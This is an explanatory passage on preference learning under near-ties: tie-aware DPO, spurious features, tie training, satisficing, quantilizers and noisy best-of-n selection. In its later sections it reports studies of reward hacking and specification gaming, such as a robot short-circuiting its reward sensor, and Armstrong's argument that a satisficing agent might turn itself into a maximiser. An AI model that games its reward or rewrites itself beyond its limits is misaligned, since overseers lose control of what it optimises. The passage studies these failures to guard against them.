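| 0 | 50% | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 47.5% / 41.5% / 10.9% | 38.7% / 47.0% / 14.3% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 87.0% / 11.4% / 1.6% | 66.8% / 29.8% / 3.3% |

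Developers who discard ties and fit Bradley-Terry to the remaining votes get the correct score gaps if raters behave as Davidson assumed. But under Rao and Kupper's assumptions, a true gap of 1 produces odds of 4.4 to 1 among the decisive votes, so the fitted gap is about 1.5.

### Adding a tie option to DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model, so it computes each answer's score from the policy as β × log(policy probability / reference probability). The gap between two answers' scores therefore measures how far training has shifted the odds between them. Developers often remove close pairs before using DPO. The Llama 3 team, for example, discarded pairs with similar answers, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*.

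They replaced the Bradley-Terry formula in DPO with each of the two older models. Training then raises the probability of a win on pairs with a clear winner and of a tie on tied pairs. Raising the probability of a tie pulls the score gap on tied pairs toward zero.

The tests covered two translation tasks and summarizing Reddit posts. For translation, a language model produced 32 versions of each sentence and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two different versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring version as the winner, lowered performance. With a tie option, training on both kinds of pairs worked about as well as ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, and the policy stayed closer to the reference policy.

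Training on ties had a larger effect on how the models scored new pairs of nearly equal translations. At β = 0.1, the score gaps on these pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2 after ordinary DPO on clear pairs. A gap that size amounts to near certainty about which translation is better. With the Rao-Kupper model and tied pairs, the standard deviation was 1.3. This model also recognized 72% of new ties, up from 33%, but its accuracy on clear pairs fell from 87% to 75%.

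Later in 2024, Liu, Ge and Zhu added a tie option to reward-model training, and Guo, Yin and colleagues added one to DPO. More recent work keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and instead uses ties to weaken spurious features.

### Why irrelevant features gain weight

DPO can learn to favour an irrelevant feature even when every label is correct, according to Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They describe each answer by a list of features. Some determine its quality, while others, such as length, only go along with quality in the training data. The score is a weighted sum of all the features. They assume that people's preferences depend only on the features that determine quality. They also assume that score gaps stay small, so that a simple curve can replace the training loss. If z is the winner's score minus the loser's, this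 curve is

log(1 + exp(−z)) ≈ constant + (z − 2)²/8

Under this approximation, training pushes the winner's lead toward 2 in every pair, however much better the winner is. Suppose the winner is 1 unit better in half of the pairs and 3 units better in the other half. In both halves, it is 1 unit longer than the loser 80% of the time and 1 unit shorter 20% of the time. With β = 1, the best fit gives quality a weight of 0.72 and length a weight of 0.34. Length gets weight because it helps raise the leads that would be too small from quality alone. When two answers then differ by 1 unit in length, the longer one scores higher unless the shorter one is better by at least 0.47 units. Length therefore decides between answers of similar quality, even though the better answer won every training pair.

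Moya and colleagues identify two ways an irrelevant feature can gain weight. In the first, winners have more of the feature on average, as in this example, and it starts to gain weight at the first training step. In the second, the feature correlates with real quality differences, which can matter even if winners don't have more of it on average. Suppose winners are shorter in 80% of the pairs with a small quality lead and longer in 80% of the pairs with a large one. Winners are then longer exactly half the time overall, but the best fit still gives length a weight of −0.52, because penalizing length raises the leads that are too small and lowers those that are too large.

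More data of the same kind doesn't remove these weights, because they depend on averages that a larger sample only measures more precisely. The researchers also tested this with small neural networks, which don't satisfy the theory's assumptions. When they then reversed the correlation between quality and the irrelevant features, the networks picked the better option only about 25% of the time, well below chance, and enlarging the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs did not help. The researchers consider the extra weight benign if the correlation in use is the same as in training.

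The theorem's claim that irrelevant features "generically" get some weight excludes cases where the two mechanisms cancel exactly. One important case is when people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with scores that depend only on quality. With unlimited data and complete training, length then gets zero weight, because responses with a given quality lead win exactly as often as the formula predicts. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) therefore overstate the problem in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* when they suggest that these methods make AIs care about every feature that correlates with true value in training.

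One of the paper's simulations used labels of this exceptional kind. The weight on irrelevant features rose early in training and then drifted down, but it was still above the predicted value after 15,000 steps. Stopping early can therefore leave some weight on those features even in the exceptional case. In some of the other simulations, the labels depended directly on the irrelevant features. Those simulations support the formula for the weights, but they don't test the claim about correct labels.

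*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found signs of a similar problem when DPO trained language models on generated text. It compared two datasets with the same prompts and the same underlying quality difference. In one, the same two models wrote all the winning and losing answers. In the other, a larger pool of models wrote them. Training progressed very differently on the two. The paper concludes that using a single pair of models exposed systematic signals unrelated to the intended preference, and that the policy exploited them.

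### How tie training works

Tie training, the remedy that Moya and colleagues propose, adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in irrelevant features. Developers either choose the winner of each pair at random or include the pair twice, once with each answer as the winner. The training loss stays the same. For a tied pair with score gap z, its average over the two labels is

½ × log(1 + exp(−z)) + ½ × log(1 + exp(z))

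When the model gives two tied answers the same score, the loss is 0.69 whichever answer the label favours. When the scores differ by 1, the loss is 0.31 if the label favours the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if it favours the other, which averages 0.81 when both labels are equally likely. At a gap of 3, the average is 1.55. A gap raises the loss under one label more than it lowers it under the other, so the average loss is lowest when the scores are equal.

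Each tied pair changes the weight on a feature in proportion to

−tanh(z/2) × difference in that feature between the two answers

If two tied answers have the same quality features, training on the pair doesn't directly change the weights on those features. If the answers differ only in length, training moves the weight on length toward zero. When several irrelevant features differ, the model can fit a single tie by having their effects cancel. Shrinking all of these weights takes many ties that differ in different ways, but developers don't have to know which features are involved.

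The table adds ties to the earlier example in which winners are usually longer. Its last column shows how much higher in quality a shorter answer must be to outscore one that is 1 unit longer.

| Training data | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Quality lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled pairs only | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| 30% ties that differ by 1 unit in length | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
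| 30% ties that differ by 3 units in length | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Ties with a large contrast work much better, because the approximate loss on a tie grows with the square of the score gap. The weight on quality rises slightly because length no longer helps predict the preferences. For the general case, Moya and colleagues prove that ties reduce the combined effect of the irrelevant features, under a further condition that excludes badly chosen sets of ties.

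In DPO, a score gap of zero leaves the odds between two answers the same as in the reference policy, just as exactly equal rewards do under a KL penalty. Training on ties can therefore keep DPO from adding a bias, but it can't remove one the reference policy already had. A reward model's scores aren't measured relative to a reference policy, so the same ties push it toward giving both answers equal scores.

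### A test with hotels

Moya and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, which had to choose the better of two hotels for a traveller. Price, distance, star rating and relevant amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other details, including the street number, the size of the lobby and the age of the building, did not matter. But in the 5,000 ordinary training pairs, the better hotel almost always had better values on these details too.

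The ties were pairs of hotels with nearly equal quality and random labels. In informative ties, one hotel had the best values on all the irrelevant details and the other had the worst. In uninformative ties, these details followed the small difference in quality, so they were similar for both hotels. The table shows how often the trained model chose the better hotel.

| Training data | Correlation as in training | No correlation | Correlation reversed |
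|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Informative ties raised accuracy by 23 percentage points when the correlation was reversed, without lowering it on ordinary test pairs. The extra data alone can't explain all of this gain, because the same number of uninformative ties raised accuracy by only 13 points. But the two kinds of tie did about equally well when there was no correlation, so a strong contrast did not always help much.

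Surprisingly, the model trained on informative ties did better with a reversed correlation than with none. The design of the tests may explain this. In the reversed test, hotels of similar quality also had similar irrelevant details. In the test without correlation, two hotels of nearly equal quality could differ greatly in those details, so even a small remaining weight on them could decide which hotel the model preferred.

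A small share of ties was enough for much of the benefit. In a separate set of runs, accuracy in the reversed test rose from 64% to about 75% when 10% of the training data were ties, and to 86% when half were. For the small neural networks, 25% ties raised accuracy from about 25% to 70%, though ties had little effect when the training set was small.

The hotel test measures choices between two given options, so it doesn't show whether training on ties makes a model write worse answers. Chen and colleagues found worse translations and summaries when they added tied pairs to ordinary DPO, but their labels were not random, and they did not select ties that differed in an irrelevant feature. Neither study settles how training on ties would affect what an ordinary chat model writes.

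### Choosing the most useful ties

Training on a tie has no effect if the model already scores the two answers equally. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Selective Tie Learning* to get the same benefit from fewer ties. They train a model on ordinary comparisons, then pick the candidate ties whose two answers it scores most differently. Picking them requires only running the model on each answer.

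The paper also derives a rule that needs more computation and estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on irrelevant features. A large score gap doesn't guarantee a reduction. When a tie changes the weight on one irrelevant feature, training can readjust the other weights, and some ties increase the total reliance. In a simple linear model, the estimates correctly predicted whether a tie would help or harm in 99.8% of cases. The simpler rule, which uses only score gaps, still did about as well in most tests. The paper proves that it is, to a first approximation, the best such rule if the differences within ties follow a certain bell-shaped distribution.

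The researchers repeated the hotel test with new ties. They copied the preferred hotel and replaced the copy's seven irrelevant details with those of another hotel, which left its quality unchanged. In another test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to prefer the safe answer to a request. The researchers inserted emojis so that safe answers usually had more of them than unsafe ones in training and fewer in the final test. Each tie paired a safe answer with a copy that had no emojis. The table shows accuracy with the correlation reversed.

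| Test | 500 ties chosen at random | 500 ties with the largest score gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

Training on 300 selected ties for hotels, or 500 for emojis, did better than training on 750 random ones. The advantage of selection shrinks as developers use more of the available ties and disappears when they use them all.

Favouring ties with large score gaps could backfire if some pairs are wrongly labelled as ties. A large gap may mean that the model relies on an irrelevant feature, but it may also mean that one answer is better. Selection would then favour the mislabelled pairs, and training on them would weaken the model's preference for quality. These tests avoided the problem because the researchers built each tie from two options of equal quality.

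### Who decides that two answers are equal?

The main practical obstacle is finding true ties. Developers who suspect a feature can edit an answer to change that feature and little else, as in the emoji test. This is harder for sycophancy, because an answer that stops agreeing with a false belief also becomes more accurate. Existing datasets contain many declared ties, but raters sometimes declare a tie because they miss a real difference.

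*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) finds ties automatically in the narrower task of updating the facts a language model knows. It measures whether two answers agree on a fact and treats pairs that give the same fact in different styles as ties. This works because the facts can be compared separately from the style. According to the paper, removing the average style bias doesn't stop style from gaining weight through its correlation with facts, so the method also limits how far training can go.

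Ties don't have to be exact. In a linear simulation by Moya and colleagues, training on ties still worked when the two answers differed slightly in quality, as long as they differed much more in irrelevant features. The quality differences favoured neither side on average.

A biased judge creates a different kind of error by passing the bias on to the model. Suppose a judge counts each extra unit of length as worth 0.2 units of quality. The judge will call two answers equal when one is 1 unit longer and 0.2 units worse. Training on such pairs pushes the model toward the same trade-off, where its weight on length is 0.2 times its weight on quality. In the earlier example, that ratio started at 0.47, so these ties would still reduce the model's length bias. If the model had started with no length bias, they would create one. Tie training can therefore make a model less biased than its original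 training data, but not less biased than the judge who selects the ties.

A developer could instead ask the judge to look harder at each close pair and pick the slightly better answer. Thornley and colleagues argue that this is riskier, because irrelevant features are especially likely to sway such judgments. If the judge slightly favours long answers, most of the winners it picks will be long, and training will strengthen the bias. When close pairs are labelled at random, the judge's opinion affects which pairs enter the training data but not which answer is labelled the winner.

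## Does settling for a good enough option avoid the problem?

Accepting any option that passes a threshold stops small score differences above the threshold from deciding the choice. But someone still has to set the threshold and decide how to choose among the options that pass, and small errors or biases can enter through either decision.

The economist Herbert Simon named this approach satisficing in the 1950s. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser’s Preference Logic*, summarizes the argument that finding the best option is an unattainable ideal because people have limited information and limited ability to process it, and their surroundings are complex. A satisficer instead searches until they find an option that is good enough.

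Suppose coffee scores 1.1 and tea scores 1.0, and any drink above 0.5 is acceptable. Both pass, and both would still pass if a small scoring error had put tea ahead. Satisficing also limits the search. If a tenth of a model's answers pass, the search stops after ten draws on average.

A fixed threshold also keeps the effect of selection from compounding over repeated training. Suppose developers pick the better of two answers, train the model to reproduce the winners exactly, and repeat. Ten rounds have the same effect as picking the best of 1,024 answers. If the developers instead keep every answer above a fixed threshold, the first round removes the failing answers and later rounds change nothing.

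### Close contests at the threshold

With a threshold, a tiny difference can still decide whether an option passes if its score is close to the cutoff. The table shows how often a satisficer suggests coffee if it draws suggestions from an evenly split policy until one passes the threshold.

| Threshold | Drinks that pass | Coffee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Coffee and tea | 50% |
| 1.05 | Coffee | 100% |
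| 1.5 | Neither | Depends on the fallback |

With a threshold of 1.05, the gap of 0.1 decides everything, as it does when the higher score always wins.

When scores vary widely, a small bias moves only some answers across the threshold. Suppose half of a model's answers contain a bulleted list, which adds 0.1 to the score, and scores otherwise follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. If the threshold accepts half of the plain answers, 51.9% of all accepted answers contain a list. That share rises to 54% if the threshold accepts 10% of the plain answers, and to 57% if it accepts 1%. In the same example, best-of-10 and best-of-100 chose an answer with a list 54% and 56% of the time, so a demanding threshold favours lists about as much as best-of-n does. Only a lenient threshold weakens the bias.

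Mistakes at the threshold usually do little harm, because answers just above and just below it are about equally good. They do more harm if passing has consequences of its own, for example when a job applicant just below the threshold gets no interview.

### Choosing among the options that pass

If many options are good enough, taking the first one found makes the outcome depend on the order of the search. An employer who reads applications alphabetically and hires the first qualified person will always choose Adams over Young if both are qualified. This rule could be more biased than the scores it replaces.

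A satisficer that samples answers from a language model and takes the first acceptable one picks each acceptable answer in proportion to the model's original probabilities. If the model suggests tea nine times as often as coffee and both are acceptable, the satisficer also picks tea nine times as often. Optimizing reward with a KL penalty preserves this ratio too, if tea and coffee get exactly equal rewards.

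### Luce's cups of coffee

A different rule treats two options as tied whenever their scores are close. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, studied preferences of this kind, in which A can tie with B, and B with C, even though A does not tie with C.

Luce's example has 401 cups of coffee. The first contains one cube of sugar, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five cubes. Someone who clearly prefers the first cup to the last still can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so they are indifferent between each cup and the next.

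Suzuki gives a formula for such preferences, which Scott and Suppes proved for any finite set of options:

A is preferred to B exactly when utility of A > utility of B + δ

Here a person notices a difference in utility only if it is greater than δ. If each step in sugar lowers utility by 0.01 and δ is 0.3, the person notices a difference only between cups at least 31 steps apart.

A developer who accepts every change that isn't noticeably worse can move a long way down such a chain. Suppose each extra paragraph lowers an answer's true quality by 0.02, and a judge notices only differences above 0.05. If the judge compares each draft with the previous one, the judge will accept twenty extra paragraphs, although together they lower quality by 0.4. If the judge instead compares each draft with the original, the third extra paragraph will fail.

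A fixed threshold avoids the inconsistency because every cup either passes or fails. But some cup must be the last to pass, even though nobody can taste the difference between it and the next, which fails. Reward clustering has the same limitation. It groups answers only if every pair is close, so it has to separate some neighbours along a chain.

### Why a satisficer might become a maximiser

An AI agent that settles for a good enough option, called a satisficer, may be able to rewrite itself or build other agents. Armstrong (2011) argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that such a satisficer could easily become as dangerous as a maximiser, an agent that always seeks the highest expected value.

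Armstrong's satisficer aims for an expected total of at least nine paperclips, so being 90% sure that it has made ten is enough. A maximiser with the same goal would expect at least as many paperclips, so the satisficer could meet its target by becoming one. For an agent that can modify itself, this may be simpler than working out a plan.

The title overstates this argument, as commenters on the post pointed out. If the agent can also meet its target by remaining a satisficer, it has no reason to prefer either remaining one or becoming a maximiser. The argument shows only that the agent's goal doesn't rule out becoming a maximiser.

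One commenter found a case in which a satisficer has to change to reach its target. A game show contestant wants an expected prize of nine paperclips. A coin toss decides whether the contestant gets eight paperclips or goes on to a second round, which offers nine and then, if the contestant refuses, ten. A satisficer would accept the nine, so its expected prize before the toss is only 8.5. A maximiser would wait for the ten, so its expected prize is 9. The satisficer can therefore reach its target only by becoming a maximiser or by committing in advance to refuse the nine.

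Another commenter proposed capping the value of each outcome instead of setting a target for the average. Under Armstrong's definition, a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips is acceptable because the average is ten. If value is capped at nine paperclips, the gamble is almost worthless. But an agent with capped values is still a maximiser, and Armstrong notes that it might obsessively count its paperclips to become slightly more certain that it has enough.

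None of this applies to a program that only picks one of several written answers, since it can't rewrite itself. For agents that can do more, one commenter observed that a satisficer isn't well defined until someone specifies what it does when several actions meet its goal. The commenter suggested that a good specification might make it safe.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed such a specification, the quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, describes it as a formal version of satisficing. A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution of actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one, and a fraction q. It works as follows:

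1. It ranks the actions by score.
2. It keeps the highest-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the trusted distribution.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their trusted probabilities.

With q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches zero it approaches a maximiser.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the property that makes this useful. Discarding the other actions and rescaling the rest to add up to 1 multiplies each remaining probability by at most 1/q, so for every action

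quantilizer's probability ≤ trusted probability / q

Now suppose each action has a hidden cost, a harm that the score ignores, and that this cost is never negative. Multiplying both sides by the cost and adding over all actions gives

quantilizer's expected hidden cost ≤ trusted distribution's expected hidden cost / q

With q = 0.01, the expected hidden cost is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution. Suppose human traders would crash the stock market in one of every million decisions, at a cost of $1 billion each time. Their expected hidden cost is $1,000 per decision. A 0.01-quantilizer would crash it in at most one of every 10,000 decisions, for an expected cost of at most $100,000 per decision. A maximiser would crash it every time if doing so scored highest.

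The bound holds no matter how wrong the scores are. According to MIRI, quantilizers also get the highest expected score of any method with the same guarantee. The bound also partly answers Armstrong, because if people would hand control to a maximiser once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer would do so at most once in 10,000.

### Near-ties under a quantilizer

A quantilizer specifies how to choose among the options that pass, but a tiny score gap can still determine which options pass. The table applies the rule to coffee and tea, where coffee scores 0.1 higher and each drink makes up half of the trusted distribution.

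| q | Coffee | Tea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% |

The size of the gap between scores makes no difference, because the quantilizer uses only their ranking. Even a tie may not preserve variety, because Carey's definition allows an arbitrary order among tied actions. At q = 0.5, if the programmer happened to list coffee first, the quantilizer would choose only coffee. Tied actions could instead share the available probability in proportion to their trusted probabilities, which would preserve both the variety and the bound.

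### What quantilizers give up

A quantilizer gives up the best options. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and the scores are accurate, a 0.1-quantilizer gets an average quality of 1.75 and a 0.01-quantilizer gets 2.67. The best of a million draws averages about 4.86.

The guarantee weakens when an agent makes many choices in a row. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes each of ten choices with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. If a language model quantilizes every word separately, even with q = 0.9, a particular 100-word answer can become up to about 38,000 times as likely. Quantilizing whole answers limits the increase to a factor of 1/q.

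The bound also fails if some actions have hidden benefits, which count as negative harm. Suppose half of the trusted actions do hidden harm worth 1,000 and the other half do hidden good worth 1,000, so the average harm is zero. If the harmful half scores higher, a 0.5-quantilizer does harm worth 1,000 every time. Carey proves that when hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation of the trusted distribution has a guarantee.

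Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In the first, a car had to reach a finish line but earned points for being far to the right. The second rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward instead of moving forward. In the third, a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring recordings of human play.

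Agents that simply maximized the score exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. But only the 0.01-quantilizer in the hopping task clearly beat plain imitation of all the recordings. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer had about 38 recordings to learn from in the hopping task but only about four in pinball, which may explain part of the difference.

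### Best-of-n as a rough quantilizer

Best-of-n has the same kind of guarantee. An answer can win only if the system draws it, and it appears in n draws at most n times as often as in one. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, give the exact formula:

probability of selection = n × original probability × (chance that a random answer scores lower)^(n − 1)

The last factor is at most 1, so best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by at most n. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same limit. A 0.01-quantilizer always picks from the top 1%, while best-of-100 does so only about 63% of the time, so the quantilizer's average quality is higher when scores are accurate (2.67 against 2.51).

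The main difference is that best-of-n becomes riskier as it draws more answers, while a quantilizer does not. In the earlier example, where one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets the highest score, a 0.01-quantilizer returns a worthless answer about 10% of the time, as does best-of-100. Best-of-10,000 returns one almost always. A quantilizer that draws 10,000 answers and picks one at random from the top 100 still returns a worthless answer only about 10% of the time.

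### Quantilizing with a corrupted reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analyzes agents whose reward signal is badly wrong in a few situations. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. An agent that seeks the highest observed reward would stay in the shower.

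Their version of a quantilizer explores every situation, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and stays there. The researchers assume that at most a fraction c of situations is corrupt and that high rewards are common enough that at least a fraction 1 − δ of situations meets this threshold.

In the worst case, every corrupt situation passes but is truly worth 0, and every other situation that passes is worth only δ. The chance of picking a corrupt one is then at most c/(1 − δ), so

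average true reward ≥ δ × (1 − c/(1 − δ))

This guarantee is highest at δ = 1 − √c, where it equals (1 − √c)².

| Corrupt situations | Best threshold δ | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.47 |

Setting the threshold too high weakens the guarantee and can eliminate it. With 0.1% corruption, the guarantee falls from 0.94 to 0.89 at a threshold of 0.99. It falls to zero at 0.999, because the corrupt situations may then be the only ones that pass. To set the threshold well, a designer needs some idea of how common corruption is.

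Everitt and colleagues point out that choosing at random would not help if the corrupt situations were scattered at random. It helps because a maximiser tends to end up where the errors are large. So in ordinary near-ties with unbiased noise, choosing at random instead of taking the higher score gives no such protection.

### Thresholds in a language model

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to language models with a method called SITAlign. SITAlign maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, while requiring others, such as harmlessness, to reach a threshold. It guides the output while the model generates text, without further training.

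To find a threshold for harmlessness, the researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model write 20 answers to each prompt in a safety dataset. A reward model scored these answers between −36 and 0, and GPT-4 judged whether each was harmless. The share of harmless answers rose with the score and exceeded 90% for scores of −12 or more. The researchers conclude that reaching −12 is enough, but that depends on the use, since up to one in ten accepted answers could still be harmful.

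They then compared SITAlign with a method that maximizes a weighted sum of the rewards. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with those of a baseline model, and they set the threshold so that SITAlign would win or tie half the time on the secondary quality. SITAlign's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than the weighted method's when the secondary quality was harmlessness, and about 10% higher when it was humour. The weighted method did better on the secondary qualities.

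The two methods thus struck different balances, and other weights might have brought the weighted method closer to SITAlign's. SITAlign also uses a weighted sum at each step, with the threshold setting the weight on the secondary reward. When the researchers raised the threshold, harmlessness improved slightly and then levelled off, while helpfulness fell. This supports the idea that continuing to raise a secondary reward brings little benefit.

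The experiment is a limited test of satisficing because SITAlign still maximizes helpfulness. If coffee and tea are both harmless, a small error in the helpfulness score can still determine which one SITAlign picks. The thresholds also apply to the average reward over possible continuations, not to each answer. If half the answers score −2 and half score −22, the average of −12 meets the threshold even though the −22 answers fall far below it. The paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces reward hacking.

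### Selection with added noise

Jain and colleagues analyze a method that adds a random number to each option's score, then picks the option with the highest total. They designed it to protect the privacy of the people whose judgments trained the reward model, but it also picks the option with the highest original score less often. The random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, with scale σ.

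With this noise, the method is the same as soft best-of-n with λ = 1/σ. As the number of draws grows, its output distribution approaches the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = σ.

This limits how far selection can exploit errors in the scores. Suppose the reward model's errors are normal with standard deviation s and independent of quality. Weighting answers by exp(error/σ) shifts the error distribution upward by s²/σ, so the selected answer's average overestimate approaches s²/σ and never exceeds it. Under ordinary best-of-n, the overestimate can keep growing in proportion to √(ln n).

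The drawback is a lower win rate, which is the chance that the selected answer scores at least as high as a random answer from the original model. The table shows both quantities for equally good answers with s = 1.

| Selection rule | Average overestimate | Win rate by learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100 | 2.51 | 99% |
| σ = 0.5, unlimited draws | 2 | 92% |
| σ = 1, unlimited draws | 1 | 76% |
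| σ = 2, unlimited draws | 0.5 | 64% |

Because the answers are equally good, these wins come entirely from error, and giving them up loses no true quality.

When answers do differ in quality, the noise limits the real gains too. If quality also has a standard deviation of 1, selection with σ = 1 and unlimited draws gets an average true quality of 1, while best-of-100 gets 1.77. Jain and colleagues write that best-of-n eventually produces worse answers than their method. This doesn't follow when errors are independent and normal, because true quality keeps rising with n.

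They tested the method with 4,096 answers per prompt, on three tests and with four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single answer, for half of the combinations of test and reward model. The last column gives the results for InferenceTimePessimism, the method by Huang and colleagues that accepts answers above a threshold with a probability that rises with the score. MMLU here means the mathematics and chemistry parts of a multiple-choice test.

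| Test and reward model | Best-of-n | With added noise | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, OASST | −5.2% | +0.3% | +0.9% |
| GSM8K, ArmoRM | +6.5% | +5.8% | +6.8% |
| MMLU, Llama-based | −12.7% | +1.9% | +4.7% |
| MMLU, ArmoRM | +8.4% | +3.4% | +8.2% |
| MATH, OASST | −5.2% | +1.3% | +1.6% |
| MATH, Llama-based | +10.8% | +9.1% | +10.7% |

Best-of-n lowered accuracy in four of the twelve combinations, and adding noise turned each of those losses into a small gain. In seven others, adding noise did slightly worse than best-of-n, though many of these differences were within the margin of error. The threshold method had a higher average than added noise in all twelve. Adding noise therefore helps protect against a bad reward model, but a graded threshold protected better in these tests.

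### Tiny gaps and huge errors

These methods protect against different errors. The table compares them on two examples. In the first, coffee scores 0.1 higher than tea, and the original policy chooses each half the time. In the second, one answer in 1,000 is worthless but scores 10 points higher than the rest, which all score the same.

| Selection rule | Coffee | Worthless answer |
|---|---|---|
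| Best-of-100 | practically 100% | 10% |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 100% | 10% |
| Added noise with σ = 1, unlimited draws | 52.5% | 96% |
| Random choice among all answers above a low threshold | 50% | 0.1% |

The quantilizer limits the damage from a huge error, but its choice between coffee and tea still depends on a tiny gap in scores. Added noise makes that choice less dependent on the gap but doesn't limit the damage from a huge error. A low threshold handles both examples well, but only because every answer passes, so it wouldn't improve the answers at all. To gain anything from the scores, a developer must raise the threshold until it rejects some answers, and then scoring errors near the threshold start to matter. Finding a good level requires an independent measure of true quality, as does tuning best-of-n to its hacking threshold.

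The base distribution, from which the options come, matters as much as the threshold. A model that already overuses a phrase will keep using it if those answers pass. The bound also weakens each time developers train the model on a quantilizer's choices and then treat the new model as the trusted distribution. Three rounds with q = 0.1 can make an action up to 1,000 times as common as it was at the start.

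The result also depends on what the agent chooses between at random. In an example based on one by Everitt and colleagues, an agent faces 100 buttons. One leads to a room with a true reward close to 1, and the other 99 lead to a room where a faulty sensor shows the maximum reward but the true reward is 0. An agent that picks randomly among high-scoring buttons ends up in the faulty room 99% of the time, while one that picks randomly between the two rooms ends up there only half the time.
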